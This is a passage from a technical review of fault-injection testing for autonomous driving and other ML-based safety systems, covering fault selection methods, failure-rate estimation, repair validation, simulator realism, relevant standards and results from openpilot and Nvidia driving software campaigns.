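Testers can also use a hazard analysis to choose when to inject a fault, without needing a trained model. For the automatic brake, the injector might wait until the car is closing on an obstacle and has less than 10 metres of margin, then corrupt the distance value. The same trigger works in every scenario, and an engineer can explain why a fault at that moment should be dangerous.

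The method assumes that the analysts listed every dangerous context and described each one precisely enough. Runs are wasted if a context is defined too broadly or so narrowly that it may never occur. When Rubaiyat and colleagues tried the method on openpilot, the hazard rate over all runs was no higher than when they injected faults at random times.

*BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) criticises that study for an error coverage of less than 36 per cent. The number probably comes from the earlier study's hazard rate of 35.8 per cent, the share of effective injections that caused a hazard. Coverage is the share of all dangerous faults that the method found, and measuring it would require a much larger set of injections for comparison.

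### Ranking the weights of a network

DriveFI corrupts the outputs of modules without analyzing the insides of the neural networks. In September 2024, Schmedding and colleagues presented a search for dangerous faults in a network's weights. They tested openpilot's network, which has 5.8 million weights, and the 21-million-weight network of Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives without a human.

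Even openpilot's smaller network has about 2.9 billion possible double-bit flips. (The published figure of 5.8 billion counts every pair of bits twice.) To choose among them, Schmedding and colleagues gave each weight an importance score:

I = (g × w)²

The score is (g × w)², where w is the weight and g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the network's error changes as the weight changes. It comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve as a straight line near one point. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −w, so the error changes by about −g × w, and squaring removes the sign. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.0001, while a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient scores 0.000004.

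The score g × w was originally used to decide which weights to remove to shrink a network, but it has some relevance to bit flips. Flipping a sign or exponent bit multiplies the weight by a factor that depends only on the bit's position and old value. The change is therefore proportional to w, so g × w ranks the weights correctly for that flip as long as the straight-line approximation holds. The approximation fails when a flip makes a weight extremely large, so only injection can show whether the ranking works.

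Schmedding and colleagues calculated the scores from recorded drives on real roads. They then flipped two bits in one weight per run and compared faults in the highest-ranked weights with 1,000 random faults.

| Weights injected | Learning by Cheating: runs with a hazard | openpilot: runs with a hazard | openpilot: runs that crossed a lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden runs) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
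| Random | 5.9% | 2.6% | 23.4% |
| Top 500 | 12% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Top 50 | 14% | 22.7% | 62.5% |

The ranking helped much more on openpilot, where faults in the top 50 weights caused hazards almost nine times as often as faults in random weights. On Learning by Cheating, they did so 2.4 times as often. Openpilot handed control back to the driver in 18.3 per cent of the top-50 runs, compared with 21.4 per cent of the random runs, even though the top-50 faults were far more dangerous. Testing with random faults alone would therefore make openpilot's safety checks look better than they are.

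Hazards were not especially rare in either network, so random injection also found many. The ranking is most useful for collecting severe cases for testing a defence. Schmedding and colleagues used four damaged versions of Learning by Cheating to test Ranger, which limits the values inside a network to the range seen in golden runs. With faults in layers 10 and 30, every run without Ranger ended in an accident, and none did with it. With a fault in layer 37, every run ended in an accident with or without Ranger, and with one in layer 38, Ranger reduced accidents only from 84.7 to 78.4 per cent. Layers 37 and 38 are close to the output, so a value that Ranger has cut back to its limit is still wrong and goes almost directly to the steering.

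These faults are not fully realistic. Memory with error-correcting codes can detect two flipped bits in a word, though it can't repair them, so a real car could stop using the damaged weight, but in the experiments the network kept using it. Three flipped bits can escape detection, and in Learning by Cheating they caused more hazards than two.

### Binary search over bits

For some networks, testers can work out the effect of many bit flips from a few injections. Chen and colleagues built the injector BinFI on the assumption that a larger error inside the network causes an equal or larger error at its output. If this holds, once a flip changes the network's answer, every flip in the same direction that causes a larger error will change it too.

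Suppose a stored number has 15 bits that are 0, worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 16,384, and any increase of 100 or more changes the network's answer. The injector first flips the middle bit, worth 128. The answer changes, so it marks that bit and the seven above it as critical. It then tries 8, 32 and 64, and none of them changes the answer, so it marks the seven lower bits as not critical. This classifies all 15 bits with four injections. The injector repeats the search for the bits that are 1, because flipping those makes the number smaller.

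Chen and colleagues compared BinFI with flipping every bit. On networks for steering and for recognising vehicles and traffic signs, BinFI found 99.56 per cent of the critical bits on average, and 99.63 per cent of the bits it marked were critical. It needed about 20 per cent as many injections as the full search. Random injection found about 19 per cent of the critical bits with the same number of injections as BinFI, and 63 per cent with as many injections as there were bits, as the formula for repeated draws predicts.

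Critical bits made up between 9 and 53 per cent of all bits in these tests, so a few random injections would have found one. BinFI is useful when engineers need a nearly complete map of the critical bits, for instance to decide which to protect. Chen and colleagues counted a bit as critical if a fault in it caused a wrong class, or a steering angle wrong by more than a set limit (5, 30 or 60 degrees), on a single image. "Critical" has a different meaning in this section's driving examples. The outputs in the BinFI tests did not control a car, so some of the errors might have disappeared in the next frame.

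The assumption about error size fails when two paths through the network cancel each other. Chen and colleagues give the example of an error x that reaches the output as 2 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0). An error of 2 has no effect, so the search would treat all smaller errors as harmless, but an error of 0.5 changes the output by 0.5. Such cases were uncommon in most of the networks they tested. However, in a version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with a layer that rescales each value using its neighbours, only 76 per cent of the bits BinFI marked as critical were in fact critical. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also rescale values in groups, so testers should check a small part of such a network exhaustively before they rely on BinFI.

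Even a fifth of an exhaustive search can take far too long. Flipping every bit in one operation of VGG16, a larger image-recognition network, would have taken more than 276,000 hours for a single image, so Chen and colleagues tested only the first 100 of that operation's more than 3 million values.

### Searching for sequences of events

Some accidents happen only after several small disturbances in a row, such as a noisy distance reading followed by a pedestrian who speeds up. The number of possible sequences grows too fast to list them all. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) treats the search as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice affects the next state. At each time step, a search program chooses a disturbance and the simulator moves forward. The program eventually receives a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts its choices to increase that reward.

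The aim is to find the most likely path to a failure. A typical reward adds up the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities and subtracts a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The program therefore learns to cause a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

For example, suppose the errors in a distance sensor's readings are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The car hits an obstacle either after one reading that is 5 metres too long or after five successive readings that are each 1 metre too long. Leaving out constants, the logarithm of the probability density is −5²/2 = −12.5 for the first sequence and 5 × (−1²/2) = −2.5 for the second. The second is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely, so the search ranks it higher, but a tester who injected only large errors would miss it.

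Lee applied the method to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions and searched for the most likely near misses. The method requires a simulator but no knowledge of the system's internal workings. An extension looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not, which would suit comparing a new software release with the old one.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found failures that were more probable, and found them more efficiently, than Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of choices by random trial. That version needed access to the system's internal state and a separate search for each starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer,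 2019) describes a version designed to remove both requirements and demonstrates it with a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road.

The search often returns failures of little use to engineers. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that it tends to find accidents the car could not have avoided, and the same kinds repeatedly. Engineers learn nothing about the software, for example, from a crash in which a pedestrian steps out one metre in front of a moving car. When the researchers added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures.

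To use this method for fault injection, testers would let the program choose faults such as late messages or corrupted distances. The program would then need a probability for every fault, which is rarely available from field data. If testers guess the probabilities, the path it finds is the most likely only under those guesses. The probability of that path also isn't the total probability of failure, since thousands of less likely paths may add up to more.

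### Turning a search into a failure rate

DriveFI's 82 per cent measures how well it selects faults, not how often faults cause hazards in service. Chen and colleagues note that random injection estimates the overall rate of silent data corruption with nearly the same accuracy as BinFI and needs far fewer runs.

Importance sampling allows testers to do both jobs with one set of runs. They draw dangerous-looking faults more often than they would occur, then give each result a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of fault x in service and q(x) is the probability with which the testers draw it, the estimated failure rate from n runs is

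(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if the run ends in a hazard and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a distance fault is equally likely in every frame, and 1 per cent of frames have a small safety margin. Testers inject 1,000 faults, half of them in small-margin frames. They see 100 hazards in those frames and none in the others. The unweighted hazard rate is 10 per cent. Each hazard in a small-margin frame has the weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the corrected estimate is 100 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.2 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 faults would have produced about two hazards on average, with about a 14 per cent chance of producing none.

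Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the frames that looked safe. Each fault injected there has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so finding one hazard there would nearly double the estimate. Finding none in 500 runs is also compatible with a hazard rate of up to 0.6 per cent in those frames, which would put the overall rate at about 0.8 per cent. If the testers have time for more runs, they should do most of them in these frames, which a guided search would never test.

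Each run is weighted by p/q, where p is the fault's probability in normal operation and q is the probability that the testers select it. This corrects the estimate only if the testers had some chance of selecting every fault that could cause a hazard. DriveFI had no chance of testing the faults it rejected, so no weighting can recover them. A simple solution is to draw a fixed share of the faults from the distribution in normal operation and the rest from the guided search. If that share is 20 per cent, q is at least p/5, so no weight can exceed 5 and one surprising run can't dominate the estimate.

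*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of this kind to train a monitor. A walking robot falls over if someone cuts its power, so an emergency stop has to bring it into a stable standing position. The monitor predicts whether this will succeed from a given state. Sun and colleagues simulate emergency stops, look for states where the monitor predicts poorly, and draw more of the next simulations from similar states while still sampling normal operation. They report that, with the same number of simulations, the monitor wrongly classifies fewer states as safe. The states in which stopping fails are also good states in which to inject any fault that triggers an emergency stop.

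TreeFI has some of the strongest results among recent methods for estimating failure rates, and much of its accuracy comes from how it weights results. Its estimates for DeiT-Tiny, an image-recognition transformer, differed from those of an older sampling method, but the two matched when Bires and colleagues applied TreeFI's weights to the older method's results. TreeFI saved the most time on the transformers. For the first layer of DeiT-Tiny, it took 20 minutes, while the older method took almost 41 hours. These tests ran the network alone on single images, and a similar gain in a driving simulator would depend on how well testers can predict which frames are dangerous.

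Testers must log the probability q when they draw each fault. An adaptive search changes its sampling probabilities after every batch, so without that record they can't calculate the weights later. Testers who have only a list of failures from a search can still fix them and use them as regression tests, but they need a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

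## Judging what the results show before deployment

A finished campaign leaves testers with a list of failures. To decide whether the system is ready for use, they have to find the cause of each failure, repair what they can, test the repairs on new faults, and estimate how often the remaining failures will occur in service. Before they see any results, they should write down the highest hazard rate they will accept.

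### From a failure to a tested repair

Testers should set some faults aside before the campaign, so that nobody can design a repair around them. For the automatic brake, suppose they set aside 300 randomly drawn faults and inject another 1,000, of which 60 cause a hazard. In all 60 runs the car fails to stop in time, so sorting the runs by symptom would give a single group. Sorting them by cause shows what to repair (the figures are invented):

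| Cause | Hazards | Missing step | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance message arrives late | 31 | Detection: no program checks the message's age | Reject old messages and use the radar |
| Camera keeps sending its last image | 18 | Detection: the plausibility check accepts an unchanged image | Compare successive images with the car's motion |
| Camera network stops | 9 | Recovery: the alarm works, but the fallback takes 1.2 seconds to start | Keep the fallback running at all times |
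| Unknown | 2 | Unknown | None yet |

To find a cause, testers compare the log with the golden run, find the first value that differs, and trace the error to the first mechanism that should have stopped it. They can test their explanation by supplying the correct value where the difference began and repeating the run. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small self-driving car that failed in four of eight runs on an indoor track. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight runs succeeded, which suggests that perception caused the failures. If perception made no difference, the chance that all four failures would occur in the runs that relied on it would be about 4 per cent.

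Some failures have no simple detector. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, discuss a network that estimates a battery's charge and a simple monitor that can block its output. If the monitor can't catch every way in which the network fails, the network itself has to meet some of the safety requirements. Fixing a failure may then involve new training data, a different model or narrower operating conditions, such as switching the function off in heavy rain.

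After a repair, testers repeat the 60 failing runs with the same scenarios and seeds, several times each if the results vary. They also repeat the golden runs, because a stricter check may make the car brake on a clear road.

Passing the old runs is weak evidence that a repair works, because the repair may fit those runs too closely. Suppose every late message in the campaign was half a second late, and the engineers reject messages older than 0.45 seconds. All the old runs now pass. But the system still accepts a message that is 0.4 seconds late, and at 15 metres per second that delay adds 6 metres of travel, which is more than the brake's 5-metre margin. The engineers should have calculated the limit from the margin, which gives 5/15, or about 0.33 seconds, at that speed and less at higher speeds.

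Testing the repair on the 300 faults set aside can expose this mistake. If 3 of them still cause a hazard, the estimated hazard rate after the repair is 1 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 2.9 per cent), even though all 60 old failures have disappeared. Once engineers use those 3 failures to improve the repair, they need a new set of unseen faults. It also helps to hold back whole kinds of fault. Skoglund and colleagues list four typical sensor failures: readings outside the valid range, a constant offset, a value stuck within the valid range, and oscillation. Engineers could develop a repair using stuck values and offsets, then test it on oscillation.

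### From test results to a rate in service

To turn a campaign's hazard rates into a number of hazards in service, testers also need to know how often each fault occurs and how long the system operates. If faults of class i arise λᵢ times an hour on average, then Tᵢ hours of operation contain λᵢTᵢ of them. A share pᵢ leads to a hazard, so the expected number of hazards is

Σᵢ λᵢ × pᵢ × Tᵢ

where the sum covers all the fault classes. The classes must not overlap, or the sum will count some hazards twice.

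Take an invented fleet of 10,000 cars that each spend 300 hours a year in town traffic, which makes 3 million hours.

| Fault class | Fault rate | Faults a year | Share that cause a hazard | Hazards a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late distance message | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 0.2% | 6.0 |
| Frozen camera image | 1 in 100,000 hours | 30 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Defective GPU | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
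| Total | | | | 9.9 |

The total is proportional to the fault rates, so if the true rates could be ten times higher or lower, it could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 hazards a year. More simulator runs will not narrow this range.

The sampling error is much smaller. Suppose the 0.2 per cent for late messages comes from 20 hazards in 10,000 runs. Its 95 per cent interval is then about 0.12 to 0.31 per cent, or 3.7 to 9.3 hazards a year. If the company accepts at most 20 hazards a year, the decision depends on the fault rate, so the best next step is to count late messages in real cars. At the assumed rate, 10,000 hours of recorded driving would contain about ten late messages, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a factor of two. Defective GPUs are too rare to count this way, so estimating their rate requires data from a large fleet.

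Fault reports from the field can show how often faults occur only if someone also recorded the hours of operation. Pan and colleagues note that such records are rare for AI systems, so they use incident reports to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

A permanent fault can cause a hazard on every trip until someone repairs it. If a frozen camera has a 1 per cent chance of causing a hazard on each trip and nobody repairs it for ten trips, the chance of at least one hazard is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. A test that simulates only one trip would underestimate this risk about tenfold. Predicting accidents also requires multiplying the hazard total by the probability that a hazard ends in an accident.

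The formula also shows why fault injection can support claims that road testing can't. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* gives the example of a million cars that each drive an hour a day, with one catastrophic failure accepted every 1,000 days. That is one failure per billion hours, and confirming it on the road would take several billion hours. A fault that arises once in 100,000 hours meets this target if no more than one in 10,000 such faults causes a catastrophe. About 30,000 simulated faults without a catastrophe would support that limit at 95 per cent confidence. However, the claim depends on the accuracy of the fault rate and the simulator, and all the fault classes together have to stay within the target.

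### Why a good result can be wrong

| Threat | Effect on the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator differs from the road or the operating room | It hides real failures or produces false ones | Repeat some harmless and some hazardous runs on real equipment |
| Testers chose convenient scenes | The hazard rate is usually too low | Compare the scenes with records from service and weight them by operating hours |
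| Testers injected one fault at a time | Every backup was working when the system needed it | Break each backup first, then inject the fault it should handle |
| Engineers retrained the model after the test | The results describe a network that nobody will use | Compare the checksums of the tested and released weights, and repeat the campaign if they differ |
| The repairs fit the injected faults | Known faults pass and similar ones still fail | Test with faults that the repair team has not seen |

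The choice of scenes can affect the result more than the choice of faults. Hegde and colleagues injected 1,000 damaging faults into a lane-centring system in each of nine scenes. The share of faults that strongly changed the car's sideways acceleration was 1.2 per cent on a straight road in daylight and 66 per cent at night with an obstacle. Faults made the car leave its lane twice in daylight, three times at night and nine times in rain.

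To estimate how often a fault will cause a hazard overall, testers weight each scene by how often it occurs. If a fault causes a hazard 0.1 per cent of the time on dry roads and 2 per cent of the time in rain, and it rains during 10 per cent of driving hours, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.29 per cent. Testing only on dry roads would give about a third of that.

The field estimate can include pairs of faults as a separate class. Suppose a camera and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, but only an inspection every 2,000 hours reveals a broken backup. On average, a broken backup goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the backup is broken about 1 per cent of the time. The camera therefore fails while the backup is broken about once in 10 million hours of driving, or 0.3 times a year in the invented fleet. This assumes that the two fail independently. A shared power supply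 could make the figure far higher.

Retraining can invalidate the results of a whole fault injection campaign because it changes many weights at once. A bit flip that was harmless in the old network may be dangerous in the new one. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change to a model, prompt, policy or tool as a repair, documenting it and retesting the parts it affects. Retesting after adding a timestamp check may take a few hundred runs, while retesting after retraining a perception network includes every part of the system that uses the network's output.

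### How well simulations match real systems

A simulator can give false confidence by hiding real failures, or raise false alarms by producing failures that never happen in reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco saw both when they ran the same driving tasks in simulation and with their small car, without injecting faults. They tested two driving systems. One was a camera network that steers directly, and the other used a depth sensor and a separate planner. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

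| Driving system and track | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, simulated objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

All the set-ups agreed on easy obstacles because nothing failed, so comparing only easy scenes would have made the simulator look reliable. There were few runs, and they used a model car, but the disagreement matters for fault injection because if the car already fails every simulated run without a fault, injecting one can't show any further harm.

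The simulated car's braking distance was also about 12 per cent shorter than the real car's. The automatic brake needs 18.75 metres to stop from 15 metres per second in simulation, so an error of that size would add about 2.6 metres on the road and use up about half of the 5-metre margin.

Studies of the gap between simulated and real driving often measure only part of it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies. Of these, 94 per cent reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 studies combined different kinds of measure, such as the realism of sensor data and the car's behaviour. Realistic images alone don't show that a simulated test will pass or fail in the same cases as a real one.

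Whether a simulator is good enough depends on the purpose of the test. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. A simulator could therefore be suitable for testing the effects of a wrong distance value but not those of a dirty lens.

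Few studies compare faults injected in simulation with the same faults on real equipment. Hegde and colleagues did so for ten faults, five of which they expected to be harmful. For the hardware tests, they ran the perception network on a computer built for vehicles and the steering controller on a separate real-time machine. Two lane departures occurred in both set-ups, all from the faults expected to be harmful. For those faults, the average steering movement was about 19 per cent larger on the hardware than in simulation.

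The comparison supports the simulation of the computers and the links between them, but it provides no evidence about the road, the car or the camera images, which were still simulated. It also used only ten faults, so even if all ten outcomes matched, the two set-ups could still disagree on up to 26 per cent of faults.

A larger difference appeared when *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) compared software injection with a neutron beam. The object-detection network YOLOv3 had a misdetection rate in the beam 8.66 times the rate from flipping single bits in software, so any field estimate based on those flips would have been too low by about that factor. Corrupting the results of a whole group of 32 GPU threads in software produced a rate close to the beam's.

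The software tests used only images in which the beam had already caused serious errors. That probably raised the error rates in those tests, so the gap for single-bit flips could be wider with ordinary images.

For the automatic brake, testers could repeat 20 of the simulated runs on a closed track, using a foam obstacle and a mix of harmless and hazardous faults. If all 20 outcomes matched, the simulator and the track could still disagree in up to 14 per cent of runs, but a single mismatch can reveal a serious error in the simulator.

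### What the rules require and what they recommend

Unlike a law, an ISO standard binds a company only if a law or contract makes it apply, or if the company claims to conform to it. Even then, some of its provisions are recommendations rather than requirements.

**ISO 26262** covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It gives each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the driving situation occurs, and how easily people could avoid the harm.

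Part 6, on software, recommends fault injection more strongly at some levels than at others. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, lists it as recommended for levels A and B and highly recommended for C and D. A table from Rapita Systems, another supplier, lists it as highly recommended only for D. The two companies may be describing different stages of testing, since ISO lists unit verification, software integration and testing of the embedded software as separate topics in Part 6. A reviewer should ask which table a report relies on. Even where fault injection is highly recommended, a company may use other methods if it justifies them.

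ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a fault-free camera network can't recognise a cyclist in low sun. It also covers gaps in the specification. A hazard in a golden run usually falls under this standard, and passing a fault-injection campaign does not show that such hazards are rare.

**ISO/PAS 8800** adds guidance on AI in road vehicles and is meant for use with the other two. Skoglund and colleagues explain that it covers the AI system and its trained models, while conventional components inside that system, such as a program that prepares the input, stay under ISO 26262. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been turned into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this has not happened for cars that drive themselves but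 may prompt the driver to take over. Without those targets, it is hard to judge whether a network's error rate is low enough.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers who claim conformity to identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions, control the risks, and verify that each control is in place and works. It does not require fault injection, but injecting a fault is a direct way to test a control meant to handle it.

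Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a set of recommendations, although the laws and regulations behind it are binding. The FDA's 2023 guidance on device software recommends more documentation, including more test records, when a software failure could cause death or serious injury. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, first finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can describe planned changes to an AI model and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A campaign on the original model should therefore specify which runs to repeat after each planned change. Manufacturers should check for later versions of both documents.

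Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures but does not prescribe fault injection. Article 9 will require providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

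- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, written before the final text, predicted that medical devices would remain subject to both the AI Act and medical device law. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Commission can limit the overlap where a product law has similar requirements. Cars are in Section B of the annex, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle-approval law.

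### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who receives a campaign report can work through these points:

- **Decision.** Find the highest acceptable hazard rate and the date on which the team set it. Ask for the reason if that date is later than the first result.
- **Version.** Compare the software versions and the checksum of the tested weights with those of the planned release.
- **Faults.** Ask what evidence supports each fault class and its rate. Look for a list of the faults that nobody tested.
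- **Scenes.** Count the separate scenes as well as the runs, and compare them with the conditions in which people will use the system.
- **Golden runs.** Check how often hazards occurred without a fault, and who is dealing with those hazards.
- **Denominators.** For each percentage, find the number of faults injected, the number that took effect and the number of missing logs. Recalculate one interval by hand.
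- **Selection.** If a guided search chose the faults, don't accept its success rate as a failure rate without the weights that correct for the selection.
- **Backups.** Look for runs in which a backup was already broken when the fault occurred.
- **Simulator.** Ask for a comparison with real equipment that uses the same quantity as the decision, such as stopping distance, and includes some failures.
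- **Repairs.** Pick three hazards and follow each one from its log to its cause, its repair and the repeated run. Then ask who kept the unseen faults and how often the team used them.
- **Field estimate.** Multiply the largest fault rate by ten. If the decision changes, ask for better data on that rate.
- **Rules.** For each claim of conformity, find the edition and the clause, and check whether the clause is a requirement or a recommendation.
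- **Reproduction.** Choose one hazardous run and one harmless run, and ask someone outside the team to repeat both from the logs.

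## Driving systems

Published fault-injection campaigns on driving software use different software, scenes and definitions of a hazard, so nobody can rank the systems by their failure rates. For example, *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) counts a violation when the car's distance from the lane centre changes by more than 0.5 metres, while DriveFI's limit is 0.80 metres. The campaigns are more useful for finding out which faults affect how a car drives.

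### Camera faults and late outputs

The simplest learned driving system is a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. In the AVFI study, Jha and colleagues tested one in CARLA, an open-source simulator of town driving. The network was trained to imitate recorded driving. Its inputs were images from one camera on the bonnet and the car's speed and location, and it had no separate perception or planning stage.

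AVFI can corrupt sensor data, flip bits in hardware, delay or drop messages, and add noise to a network's weights. For the camera tests, Jha and colleagues used two kinds of image noise, solid patches, transparent patches, and water drops. The car completed fewer missions and committed more traffic violations per kilometre than in runs without faults, and both measures varied more. The paper includes plots of these results but not the values or the number of runs, so it offers little basis for ranking the five faults.

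Delays had a clearer effect. Violations per kilometre rose significantly when AVFI delayed the network's commands by 5 to 30 frames. The simulator ran at 15 frames per second, so the longest delay was 2 seconds. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres in that time, although Jha and colleagues call it "a mere 2 s". The 5-frame delay, a third of a second, is closer to what an overloaded computer might cause.

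In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) give exact figures for lost camera frames. They ran the driving software on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles, and connected it to CARLA on a separate workstation. They tested PilotNet, a network that turns front-camera images directly into steering commands, and a modular system with a perception network, a learned planner and a conventional controller. The table gives the percentage of successful missions.

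| System and task | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, sharp turn | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Modular, following a car | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |
| PilotNet, lane following | 100 | 100 | 94.2 | 90.3 |
| PilotNet, sharp turn | 98.4 | 98.4 | 92.6 | 84.6 |

Overtaking suffered most, probably because the car has to judge another vehicle's position and speed while changing lanes. The cameras deliver 10 frames per second. If frames drop out independently, a 10 per cent loss rate produces a gap of three or more frames only about once in two minutes, so short gaps were probably enough to spoil many of the overtaking missions. A campaign that tested only car-following would have missed these failures.

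The sharp turn is the only task that both systems attempted. PilotNet did four percentage points worse than the modular system at the highest loss rate. The modular system's percentages are consistent with 240 runs per setting, and if PilotNet had about as many, chance could easily explain the gap. These results therefore don't show that removing the intermediate stages makes a driving system more fragile. PilotNet also controls only the steering, so it avoids the decisions that make overtaking hard.

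Yuan and Kurdahi mainly wanted a language model to write the tests. The model receives an ordinary scene and a description of a fault, and writes a program that runs the scene with the fault. For the modular system, 68 per cent of the untrained model's programs compiled and 81 per cent of those ran, so about 55 per cent were usable. After training on 600 corrected examples, about 89 per cent were usable.

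The generated tests followed the same trends as the hand-made ones, but with 10 per cent of frames lost, overtaking succeeded in 62.3 per cent of the generated tests and 54.6 per cent of the hand-made ones. The generated tests are better suited to finding failures than to estimating the failure rate, because the training examples included only tests in which the fault made the driving worse.

### Following an error from the processor to the road

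An error can disappear at any stage of multi-stage software, so the Kayotee tool injects faults at several levels of Nvidia's driving software and records how far each error gets. At the lowest level, it flips one or two bits in the result of a processor instruction. At a higher level, it overwrites variables that modules pass to each other, such as the number of detected objects or the position of the lane. It can also overwrite the final steering, throttle and brake commands, which tests the car and surrounding traffic without involving the software.

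Jha and colleagues use four fault models for module variables: a random value, a fixed value, a multiple of the correct value, and no value. The fixed value represents worst cases, such as a speed controller whose output stays at its maximum.

A run counts as masked if every monitored value stays within the range of the golden runs. Otherwise, it counts as a crash or hang, or as a silent data corruption. A corruption that changes a command to the car is an actuation error, which may lead to a traffic violation, an unsafe gap or an accident. Suppose 300 bit flips change a value inside the software and 20 of them change a command. The later stages then removed the other 280 errors, and engineers can look for the stage that removed most of them.

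This classification needs golden runs that closely resemble one another. If the golden runs vary widely, an error can fall within their range and be classified as masked. Jha and colleagues wrote a synchronisation module to keep the vehicles' movements similar from run to run.

The Kayotee paper omits its numerical results, including which module is most vulnerable, because of Nvidia's proprietary restrictions. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* later reported figures for Nvidia's software, including the 2,400 bit flips that caused no hazard. The researchers ran the Kayotee experiments on ordinary processors and graphics cards instead of the computer that Nvidia builds for cars. They left out faults in memory and caches because they assumed that error-correcting codes protect those components.

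### Weather, radar faults and driver alerts in openpilot

Openpilot uses radar to keep its distance from the car ahead and a camera to stay in its lane. Rubaiyat and colleagues simulated a car that starts at 60 miles per hour behind another vehicle. In four scenarios, the vehicle ahead drives at a constant lower speed or changes speed, and in the fifth it brakes to a stop. Each run took about 4.5 minutes, so the 5,640 runs with triggers from the hazard analysis took roughly 18 days of computing.

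The fifth scenario was the most dangerous. There, 45 per cent of the faults that took effect led to a hazard, compared with 32 to 37 per cent in the others. This fits the hazard analysis, in which failing to brake is dangerous whenever the car is closing on the one ahead. The kind of fault made a larger difference:

| Fault | Faults that took effect | Share that led to a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on the camera image | 140 | 92.9% |
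| Changed contrast | 139 | 56.1% |
| Mud or snow on the lens | 140 | 51.4% |
| Falling snow | 140 | 40.7% |
| Fog | 139 | 0% |
| Changed brightness | 140 | 0% |
| Blur | 126 | 0% |
| Random errors in radar readings | 432 | 35.6% |
| Radar reports a car that isn't there | 155 | 21.9% |
| Radar misses the car ahead | 108 | 8.3% |
| Wrong steering angle | 190 | 31.1% |
| Wrong speed | 138 | 8.0% |

The camera results are weak evidence about openpilot. Its vision software was not public, so Rubaiyat and colleagues wrote a substitute that used a network with ten hidden units and an edge detector on recorded images. An edge detector may mistake bright streaks of rain for lane markings, which would explain why rain was so much worse than fog. The radar results are better evidence because the researchers injected those faults directly into openpilot's control software.

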